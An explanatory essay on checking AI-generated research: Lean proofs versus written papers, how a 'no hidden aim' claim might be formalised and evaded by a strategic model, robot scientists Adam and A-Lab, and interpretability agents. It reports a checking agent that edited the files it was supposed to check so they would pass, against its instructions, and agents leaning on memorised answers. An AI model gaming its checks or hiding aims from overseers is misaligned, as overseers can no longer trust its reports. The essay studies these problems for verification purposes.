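Before the release, OpenAI sought advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that laboratories formalise proofs as far as possible, state clearly which results they have not formalised, and provide a trusted statement file for comparator with each formal proof. It also suggests machine-readable links between the written papers and the formal code.

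A dispute over an earlier OpenAI result shows why those links are useful. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and released a paper with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. For example, one lemma in OpenAI's paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker.

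Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They argue that it does not certify the written proof, though they do not claim that proof is wrong. They illustrate this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

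Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore this mismatch, but someone who wants to understand why it is true cannot. Interpretability researchers usually can't ignore such a mismatch either, because the explanation is the result they are after.

### Why the problem stays manageable

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. By their measure, resolving its ambiguities is even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. But a mathematician who wants to trust one theorem only needs to settle the meaning of its statement, and three things make this feasible.

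The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but the formal proof takes millions. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that its model had also formalised. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

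Mathematicians also share the definitions behind the statement. A person who writes "prime" or "continuous" in Lean can use Mathlib's definition, which many others have built on. If the definition of "prime" were badly wrong, somebody would probably have noticed when a textbook theorem about primes turned out to be unprovable. New definitions outside the library lack this protection. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard noted that Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities that are equal under the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another million-dollar problem. Anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would have had to define them first, and readers would have had to check those definitions too.

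Finally, when a formal statement contains a mistake, people can demonstrate it to anyone. The number 2 refutes the FormalMath statement above. In 2022 a reader of an OpenAI blog post noticed that a formal hypothesis had the letter f where it should have had g, and OpenAI's Stanislas Polu agreed at once that this made the problem much easier (Zulip Chat Archive, 2022). Provers now help find such mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a project by Boris Alexeev in which attempts to formalise Erdős problems exposed a missing hypothesis in one and a condition on the wrong variable in another.

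These protections work better against formal statements that are too strong than against ones that are too weak. Provers fail on a statement that is too strong, so people look for the reason, but when a prover succeeds on one that is too weak, people who were hoping for a proof have less reason to look. People re-examined Problem 124 partly because its proof was so short. A weakened statement that still took a long proof could go unnoticed for longer.

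### What would "this model has no hidden aim" mean formally?

Suppose a company wants a certificate that its model has no hidden aim. Someone has to state that claim as a theorem before anyone can prove it.

One candidate statement is that for every input x in a set X, the model's output M(x) is not in H, a set of harmful outputs. This is as short as a typical statement in Mathlib, and it is precise once people have fixed X and H, although choosing H would be contentious. But it describes behaviour rather than aims, so a model that waits for a situation outside X to do harm would satisfy it, and a well-meaning model that once gave dangerous advice by mistake would violate it.

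A formal statement about how the model responds to being observed comes closer to what people mean by a strategic model. It might require the model to behave identically on any two inputs that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test. Someone then has to list the signs, and the model may respond to one that is not on the list. Even with a complete list, a strategic model that pursued its aim a little in every conversation, tested or not, would pass, while a harmless model that remarked "this looks like a test" would fail.

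The statement could instead be about the model's internals: no part of the network represents an aim that the model conceals from its developers. This is closest to the original question, but "represents", "aim" and "conceals" would need definitions in terms of weights and activations. Researchers have no shared library of such definitions, and no established theorems that would break if one of them were wrong. The statement is only one sentence long, but most of what a reviewer would have to check is in the definitions it leaves out.

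Software engineers have faced a milder form of this difficulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets a formal specification. Although the developers had designed the system themselves, they had to revise the specification many times before it matched what they wanted the system to do. Nobody designs a neural network's aims in that sense, so its developers have no design to compare a definition with.

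It would also be harder to show that a definition was wrong. To refute a definition of "no hidden aim", a critic needs a model that has a hidden aim but still satisfies the definition. Researchers can deliberately train models with hidden aims, and one that clearly satisfied the definition would be enough to reject it. If none does, they have learned that the definition excludes the kinds of aim they know how to plant. To test it against an aim that arose unplanned, they would first need another way to know the aim was there.

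## Robot scientists: yeast genes and new materials

When a robot reports what a gene does or which compound it has made, people have to judge the claim from measurements that may fit several explanations, because laboratory science has no equivalent of the kernel, the program that checks formal proofs. Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, worked on questions precise enough for people to check its answers by other methods. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders, had a less precisely defined task. Its developers announced dozens of "novel" materials in 2023, then published a correction more than two years later that changed the meaning of "novel".

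### How Adam proposed and tested gene functions

Ross King and colleagues, most of them at Aberystwyth University in Wales, built the robot scientist Adam to fill a gap in yeast biology. Biochemists believed that certain reactions took place in yeast, so there had to be enzymes driving them, but nobody knew which genes coded for these "orphan enzymes".

Adam started from a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells consume and produce. King's team wrote the model in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. In simplified form, part of such a model might say:

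- Gene G codes for enzyme E.
- Enzyme E turns substance A into substance B.
- The cell needs B to grow.

The computer can use these lines to predict how a strain without G will grow with and without added B. For an orphan enzyme the first line is missing, so Adam reasoned backwards, using standard bioinformatics software to search a general database of genes and proteins for yeast genes that might supply it. Adam then reasoned forwards to find an experiment whose outcome would depend on whether the guess was right.

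One of the orphans was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Adam proposed three genes that might encode it. To test each one, the robot took a strain lacking that gene from a freezer of thousands of strains and compared its growth with that of ordinary yeast. It measured how cloudy each culture was at least every half hour, since a cloudier culture contains more cells. Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. A technician refilled its supplies, removed the waste and stayed nearby in case something broke, but did not choose the hypotheses or the experiments.

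The differences in growth could be subtle, because yeast often has several genes with overlapping functions, and when one is missing another may do part of its work. King and colleagues think this overlap is one reason nobody had matched these genes to their enzymes before. The effects could be small, so Adam needed a statistical test. Its software used the growth curves alone to predict which cultures lacked the gene, then repeated this with randomly shuffled labels to measure how often it would do equally well by chance. For BNA3, one of the three candidates, the software was right 73% of the time, and it did as well in fewer than 1% of the shuffles.

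### How well Adam's findings held up

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and 18 passed the usual 5% threshold. If all 20 had been wrong, about one should have passed by chance. King and colleagues counted 12 of the 18 as new findings, since five of the others already had strong support in the literature and one had a competing explanation.

The hypothesis with the competing explanation was that the gene BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase. Adam's software could tell the BCY1 cultures apart with 92% accuracy, the second-best score of all 20. But biologists already knew that BCY1 codes for a protein that inhibits an important signalling enzyme, and losing that protein could by itself explain the unusual growth. The measurement was sound, so repeating it would not have made the conclusion less doubtful.

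The hypotheses with earlier support also provided a check on Adam's experiments. King's team searched the literature after the experiments and found strong evidence for six of Adam's 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated these enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The team therefore had six questions with known answers that were missing from Adam's database. Adam's experiments confirmed five of them at the 5% threshold, but not the sixth. Six cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that the experiments usually confirmed a hypothesis when it was true.

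Growth is only indirect evidence of what an enzyme does, so the team also tested the three lysine genes by hand. They purified the protein that each gene codes for, mixed it with the starting materials of the reaction, and measured whether the expected product appeared. They ran one control with a different protein and another with none. All three proteins carried out the reaction, including the one from YER152C, a gene that had only just passed Adam's own test. Testing purified proteins was a better check than growing the same strains again, because a side effect of deleting a gene, like the one suspected for BCY1, cannot affect the result.

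The team directly tested only two of Adam's 12 new findings, plus one function that was already known, and the tests supported Adam's conclusions in all three cases. For the other ten findings, the team relied on the growth curves. No outside group seems to have repeated the whole set of experiments.

Anyone who wanted to check Adam's results would have unusually good records. Adam made more than 6.6 million measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves. The team linked these data to the reasoning behind the experiments in a tree of over 10,000 research units, ten levels deep. Each study is divided into cycles of experiments, then trials, tests and replicates. A sceptic can start from a claim about a gene and work down to the individual cultures that support it. People rarely keep such complete notes, but a robot produces them as a by-product, because software has to specify every step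 before the hardware can carry it out.

The records also helped to answer a question that the experiments weren't designed for. King's team went back through the data and found that most of the strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than ordinary yeast, although biologists had commonly assumed that ordinary yeast grows about as fast as it can. The records could not include an explanation that Adam had never considered, and the objection to the BCY1 result came instead from what biologists already knew about the gene.

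### How the A-Lab chose, made and identified its powders

The A-Lab belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work. People then helped it make two more by regrinding or reheating samples that had failed.

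The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of the calculated properties of compounds, many of which nobody has made. The team kept compounds that were stable or nearly so according to the calculations and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals. They removed any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a dataset of recipes extracted by computer from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. From these, the team chose 58 for which they could easily get ingredients. They later found earlier reports of a few, but believed 52 of the 58 had never been made.

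For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. The robots weighed out the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls in a centrifuge, dried the slurry, and baked it in a furnace for four hours. If no recipe produced a sample that was more than half target material, a second program looked for a better route. One success was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first recipes all stalled at two intermediate compounds that had little energy left to drive a further reaction. The program found ingredients that avoided these compounds, and the yield rose to 75%.

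The lab still had to establish what was in the crucible, and for this it used X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of atoms in regularly repeating layers. X-rays reflected from these layers reinforce one another only at certain angles θ, given by

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance over which the layers repeat, and n is a whole number. A detector therefore records a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If a powder contains several compounds, their patterns are added together.

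A neural network compared each pattern with those of known compounds and with a simulated pattern for the target, because no measured pattern for the target was available. A second program then used *Rietveld refinement*, adjusting a model of the sample (how much of each compound it contains, how far apart the atoms are, how large the grains are) until the calculated pattern matched the measured one. The developers had trained this program by rewarding it for reducing the mismatch. According to the supplementary information of Szymanski and colleagues, the developers trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

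A close match shows that a proposed mixture could have produced the pattern. It doesn't rule out other mixtures that would match as well, and nobody had rewarded the program for checking for them.

### What the critics found

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, described serious problems with it on X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then suggested a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined all 43 claimed compounds and concluded that none of them was new.

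In 36 cases the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up most of the sample. Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in these:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern is a very poor fit to the measured one | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the structure that was predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
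| The lab identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it | 3 |

Some compounds had two or three of these errors, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate with the improved recipe, had none. According to the A-Lab team's supplement, mineralogists described this compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that came out after the team had submitted theirs.

The most common error is overlooking disorder in how the atoms are arranged. The Materials Project describes each compound as if every kind of atom had its own fixed positions, because random arrangements are hard to calculate. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. A chemist who predicts an ordered crystal and makes a disordered one has the right atoms in the right proportions, but may have made a compound that was catalogued decades ago.

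Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, shows how the critics could tell whether the metals in a crystal were ordered. In the predicted crystal, the magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered and the layers repeat every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays with a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.2), so θ is about 10.6°. Chemists plot twice this angle, so there should be a peak near 21.1°. If the two metals are mixed at random, all the layers are alike on average, the repeat distance is half as long, and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's pattern had no peak there, as expected if the metals were mixed.

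The spacing of the atoms also suggests that the A-Lab made a familiar, random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide instead of the predicted compound. In such a mixture, the spacing changes roughly in proportion to the amount of nickel, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample had a spacing of 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% required by the formula Mg₃NiO₄. The lab had evidently combined its ingredients well, but its developers reported the predicted compound as a success even though they had fitted the data with a disordered structure.

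In other cases, X-rays could not have shown whether the team had made its target compound. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony have 50 and 51 of them, so the two elements look nearly identical. The ordered compound that the team was aiming for has almost the same X-ray pattern as a disordered one that chemists reported in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with the known compound and some tin oxide, so they saw no reason to assume a new one.

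Leeman and colleagues use these examples to criticize the A-Lab's method, which they argue looked only for evidence that the target was present. To show that a material is new, a chemist also has to rule out the known compounds that the same ingredients could form, and usually has to measure the composition of a nearly pure sample. They therefore consider it anomalous to call a sample a success when only half of it is the target.

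Leeman and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own analysis. They had to reconstruct the diffraction data from plots published by the A-Lab's developers, so their data were poorer than the original, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. The published structure files were more useful, because anyone could open one and see that it differed from the prediction.

### The reply and the correction

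Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided further data and argued that it confirmed the lab had made the compounds. He conceded that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". According to VentureBeat, the new evidence supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. That would not have answered the main objection, since an ordered compound and its disordered version have the same ingredients.

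Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published their formal *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026. It explains that they had refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers had examined the new analysis. They removed one of the original 41 compounds because it had been in the lab's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. This lowered the reported success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. These 36 compounds are not the same set as the 36 in the critics' table. They also wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

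The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* also now states near the beginning that a synthesis succeeds if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. The original version mentioned this only in the methods section, for cases where the first fit was poor. The one-line summary beneath the abstract still says the lab discovered 41 novel compounds, at least in the copy on PubMed Central.

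Szymanski and colleagues have therefore given up the claim their critics attacked most strongly, while defending most of the rest. They maintain that in each of the 36 cases a satisfactory fit is possible only if the target is included. This directly answers Leeman and colleagues, who had rejected many of the original fits as very poor. But the new analysis does little to address the most common error, the lack of evidence that the products were ordered. Under the corrected definition a disordered product counts as a success, so we can't tell from the figure of 36 how many of the ordered crystals in the database the lab made.

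A table in the corrected supplement shows how much the change in the meaning of "novel" matters. For each target, it lists any published report of the same or a closely related material. The lab had claimed to have made 42 of the 57 remaining targets, counting the inconclusive cases and the two that people helped with. The table lists a published report for 38 of those 42, but for only six of the 15 that the lab failed to make. So the lab had claimed success with 38 of the 44 targets that had such a report, but only four of the 13 that didn't.

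This is not necessarily the robots' fault, because a compound can probably be made again if somebody has already made it or something close to it, whereas a compound that exists only in a database may be impossible to make. But it makes the headline success rate, even after the correction, a poor guide to how often the A-Lab would succeed with a compound that nobody has made before, which is what most readers of the original paper would have wanted to know.

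### Why people could settle one question more easily than the other

The A-Lab ran into more trouble than Adam mainly because the two investigated different kinds of questions. Their subjects do not explain it, since neither yeast nor powders change in response to what researchers conclude about them. Adam tested whether particular genes code for particular enzymes. That leaves some room for argument, since one enzyme can drive several reactions, but biochemists broadly agree on what would count as evidence, and they can get it by purifying the protein.

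The A-Lab's developers asked whether it could make new materials, but both "make" and "new" needed definitions. A material might be new because it is missing from a particular catalogue, because no chemist has ever reported it, or because the lab's software had not encountered it before. The original paper used the first test but gave many readers the impression of the second, and the correction settled on the third. There is also no one obvious answer to whether a disordered crystal is the same material as an ordered one. Leeman and colleagues note that even doped silicon, which is ordinary silicon with a trace of another element, may or may not count as a different material depending on the field. Two chemists who each wrote a program to check the A-Lab's results could easily have disagreed about Mg₃NiO₄ without either making a mistake.

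Adam and the A-Lab both relied on incomplete databases and mistook known things for new ones. This did little harm in Adam's case, because its claim was about what a gene does, and earlier publication didn't make that claim less true. The A-Lab's result depended partly on the materials being new, so the same kind of gap in its data undermined the result itself.

The two teams also rechecked their robots' work differently. King's group used a different kind of measurement, which could expose errors that the growth experiments shared. Szymanski's group had more skilled people reanalyze the same diffraction patterns. That can correct a program's bad fit, but even an expert can't reliably tell tin from antimony in a pattern if the instrument can barely distinguish them.

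Even so, outsiders corrected the A-Lab's claims. They found most of the problems from plots and structure files, without needing access to the laboratory or its software. The lab had produced its results in 17 days, but the correction took almost 26 months. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and nothing in this episode suggests that the people who check such work have sped up as much.

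The delay did not damage the evidence. The patterns from 2023 were the same in 2026, and the powders could not influence which analysis prevailed, as a strategic model might. Leeman's group and Szymanski's could propose different explanations, and any chemist who doubted both could mix the same ingredients, heat them for four hours and measure the result again.

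## An AI agent explains circuits that have no agreed explanation

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an AI agent on six circuits from small language models like GPT-2. Nothing suggests that such models behave differently when researchers study them, so this was not a concern. But the researchers could not find a reliable answer key. The agent's explanations often agreed with those that human experts had published, but it was hard to tell how meaningful that agreement was.

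### How a circuit completes a sentence

GPT-2 small can do the indirect-object task described earlier. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". To do this, it relies heavily on its *attention heads*, components that pass information from earlier words to the current one. A head weights each earlier word and takes most of its information from the words with the largest weights. Researchers number heads by layer and position, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

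In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published an explanation of how these heads find the right name. In outline:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence.

Other heads help to detect the repetition, and a few push against the right answer, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident.

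Researchers test claims like these with *activation patching*. They run the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual one, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". Then they rerun the original, replacing one head's output with its output on the counterfactual. If the probability of "Mary" drops, the head was contributing to the right answer. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or it may carry the same information in both sentences. Researchers need to test more counterfactuals to find out which.

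### What the agent did

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent circuits that people had already located and asked it to explain what each component did, a step researchers still mostly do by hand. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and could patch activations, look up a head's attention weights, and use the *logit lens*. The logit lens treats a component's output as if it were the model's final answer and lists the words it would make most likely.

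For each component, the agent received 20 example sentences and some initial measurements. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses that could explain them, and proposed experiments to tell the hypotheses apart. A separate program ran the experiments. This continued until the agent submitted a final hypothesis, which took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar functions.

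In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, one of the name movers. It noticed that when Gregory was giving something to Joseph, the head put a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph". It proposed five explanations, including that the head attends to recipients of gifts, that it attends to whoever is not acting, and that it only attends to words near the start of the sentence. To test these, the agent wrote new sentences, replacing giving with talking or listening, swapping the order of the names, and adding a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the next word.

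The six circuits came from published studies:

| Task | Example and expected answer | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 other layers | 2 |
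| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → O | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | "What color is the pencil?" → blue | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "Box F contains the" → apple | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by showing each of its explanations of a component to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5, along with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit. GPT-5 picked the description that fit the explanation best, and the agent got credit if the component belonged to that group. A separate score, which needed no judge, measured how much the components in the agent's groups overlapped with those in the experts' groups.

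The agent did fairly well on these scores, though it rarely matched the experts completely. The scoring was generous in that a judge choosing among a few descriptions will sometimes choose correctly even if the explanation is vague. For the greater-than circuit, which has only two groups, guessing would be right about half the time.

### Why agreement with the experts was weak evidence

Haklay and colleagues looked into the disagreements and found that the experts were not always right. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them.

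The label still has some basis. The head may behave more regularly on the sentences in the original study, and 42% is a lot for one position among many. But nobody has settled how often a head must show a behavior to be named after it. An agent could lose marks for describing the head more cautiously.

The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. Its discoverers grouped 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to look up the object in the right box. Haklay and colleagues measured how often each head attended most strongly to the correct object across 500 examples. The rate was 90% for one head, 2% for another, and below 50% for 28 of the 40. Some of those 28 may still belong in the group, because a head can contribute to the right answer without attending most strongly to it, but the description fits some heads better than others.

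Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system. They gave Claude a fixed set of measurements for each component and asked for an explanation in a single pass, without further experiments. This system scored about as well as the agent, so either the agent's experiments added little or the score could not measure what they added.

The agent's account of head 9.9 suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The agent reported that the head responds to people but not to companies or other non-human entities. The published description doesn't mention such a limit, so the agent would get no credit for discovering one. It would also lose no credit for writing, in the same write-up, that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

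The most serious problem was memory, because an agent that can recall the published answer can score well whatever its experiments show. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for Mary and John without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. It named all four S-inhibition heads and all three name movers correctly, but added a few wrong heads elsewhere. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published work.

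This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and still made mistakes. An agent can also benefit from what it has read without having memorised a circuit. Claude said it did not know the entity-tracking circuit, yet it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example. Newer models may run better experiments than Claude Opus 4.1, but they have probably also read about more circuits.

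### Shuffling the data to test for memory

Haklay and colleagues tried to find out whether the agent was using its data or its memory by corrupting the data. They randomly rearranged the results of each experiment and mixed them with the real ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent gets the real data at α = 0 and only shuffled data at α = 1. Both the agent and the single-pass system got much worse once α rose above 0.7. Memory alone can't explain their scores, because a system that relied only on memory would do equally well at every α.

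Below that level they lost very little, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.81 on the recipient, "Joseph", and almost none elsewhere, and shuffling moves the 0.81 to "store". With α = 0.5, both words end up with a weight of about 0.4. In the next sentence, the real signal will again be on the recipient, but the false one will probably be on a different word, so a careful reader could still find the pattern by comparing sentences. With α = 0.8, the recipient's weight falls to about 0.16 and the false signal rises to 0.65, which makes the pattern much harder to see. Good performance at moderate noise could therefore come from memory or from competent analysis.

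The collapse at high noise could also occur if an agent accepts a remembered answer when the data roughly agree with it and abandons that answer when they clearly don't. Such an agent would fail on shuffled data just as this one did, so the test can't show whether this agent would have found the answer on a circuit it had never read about.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues proposed partly replacing expert explanations with a test that uses only the network. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions.

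Each head has two sets of weights that researchers can exchange separately. The KQ weights determine which words the head attends to, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swapped first one set and then the other, and compared the model's predictions before and after on 40 examples. They defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

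dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)].

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the swap leaves every prediction unchanged. If swapping the KQ weights gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV weights gives 0.16, the distance is the average of their square roots, ½ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3.

A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score is the standard measure of this. If a head's average distance is a to the others in its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. This score lies between −1 and 1, and the score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

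On the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, random groupings scored −0.28 and the experts' grouping scored 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and the single-pass system's averaged −0.08, both better than chance but clearly worse than the experts' grouping. Results varied a lot between runs, and the single-pass system's best run matched the experts' 0.21. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to pick out the more coherent runs.

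If the new score measures anything useful, runs that score well should also agree with the experts. Kendall's rank correlation between the score and expert agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking and 0.32 for coloured objects. For the Mary-and-John circuit in Pythia-160M, it was only 0.03.

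The last figure is hard to interpret because the swapping test might have failed on that circuit, or the experts' groups might be poor. Head 2.6, the doubtful previous-token head, belongs to the same circuit. Haklay and colleagues designed the test because expert explanations had proved unreliable, but they had little besides those explanations to compare it with. The circuit with the highest correlation is also the only one that Claude had demonstrably memorised.

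Even a perfect silhouette score would not show that an explanation is correct, because the test does not use the explanation. Suppose an agent groups the three name movers together and wrongly describes them as heads that respond to the names of months. The description does not change how interchangeable the heads are, so the score stays the same. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

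### More than one explanation may fit

Even a more careful study by experts might not supply the missing answer key. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that many incompatible ones passed the field's own causal tests.

Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether the first is on without the second, then whether the second is on without the first, and combine the answers. Both methods give the same outputs, so only the network's internal steps could distinguish these competing explanations. Even experiments on those steps may not settle the question, because Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could match a network's internal states, and that several different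 parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour.

There is some evidence of this in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search method found structurally different circuits for the same task when the input text changed, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and that these circuits were functionally interchangeable. The disagreement might be harmless if this were always true, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied researchers' choices of method within defensible limits, found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that two common ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

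Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of judging an explanation by whether it is good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model, rather than seeking the one true explanation. This makes the task better defined, but someone has to choose the purpose first. An explanation that predicts which name GPT-2 will write next may be useless to someone who wants to stop it from writing that name.

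### Checking the experiments rather than the write-up

Researchers who don't know the right answer can still check whether an agent's conclusion follows from its experiments. Bai and colleagues built a second AI agent to do this. It receives a study's plan, code, data and report, and uses a checklist to assess whether the results support the conclusions and whether the code runs. It also checks whether a fresh run without access to the report gives the same results, and whether the findings hold on new data or in another model.

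Their clearest success was on the Mary-and-John circuit. The checking agent caught the contradiction described earlier, a report of strong support despite a score of −4.2%, and noted that the report gave no measure of uncertainty. The human reviewer noted only that the result was insufficiently justified. Haklay found that Claude could recite this circuit, which makes it more plausible that the first agent was repeating a remembered conclusion, as Bai and colleagues suspected.

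Across 30 studies, human reviewers found 87 problems. The checking agent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its agreement with the human reviewers was above 80% when it could run the code, but fell to about 45% on average when it could read only the report, or could read the code without running it. Evidence from the code sometimes favoured the study under review. One reviewer criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without giving a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load.

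The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and each study had only one reviewer. They also rated the checking agent's work above 4.7 out of 5, so no outsider has confirmed the 51 extra problems. The agent missed 20 problems that people caught. In one, a report presented an effect of 0.13 as an average over a whole set of tasks, when it came from translation alone.

In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. Lean's developers use a similar sandbox to contain untrusted proofs, but here the checker had to be contained.

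Checking the experiments catches conclusions that the data contradict, but it helps less with head 2.6, where the data are clear and the dispute is over what to call them.

### Planting the answer in advance

When a natural network has no known correct explanation, researchers can deliberately train a *planted answer* into a model. This is a rule, objective or behaviour that they can score an investigator's findings against.

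In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x. Given c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each x and another averages over the letters. Researchers know each component's role because people wrote the program. Khan and colleagues left out two networks that perform the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the published answer.

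Their agent also worked by observing, guessing and testing. They ran it with several language models, then tried three of these on a natural circuit, ten components that the model Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers:

| Model running the agent | Planted circuits: quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Planted circuits: overall task identified | Natural circuit: roles correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
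| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 8 |
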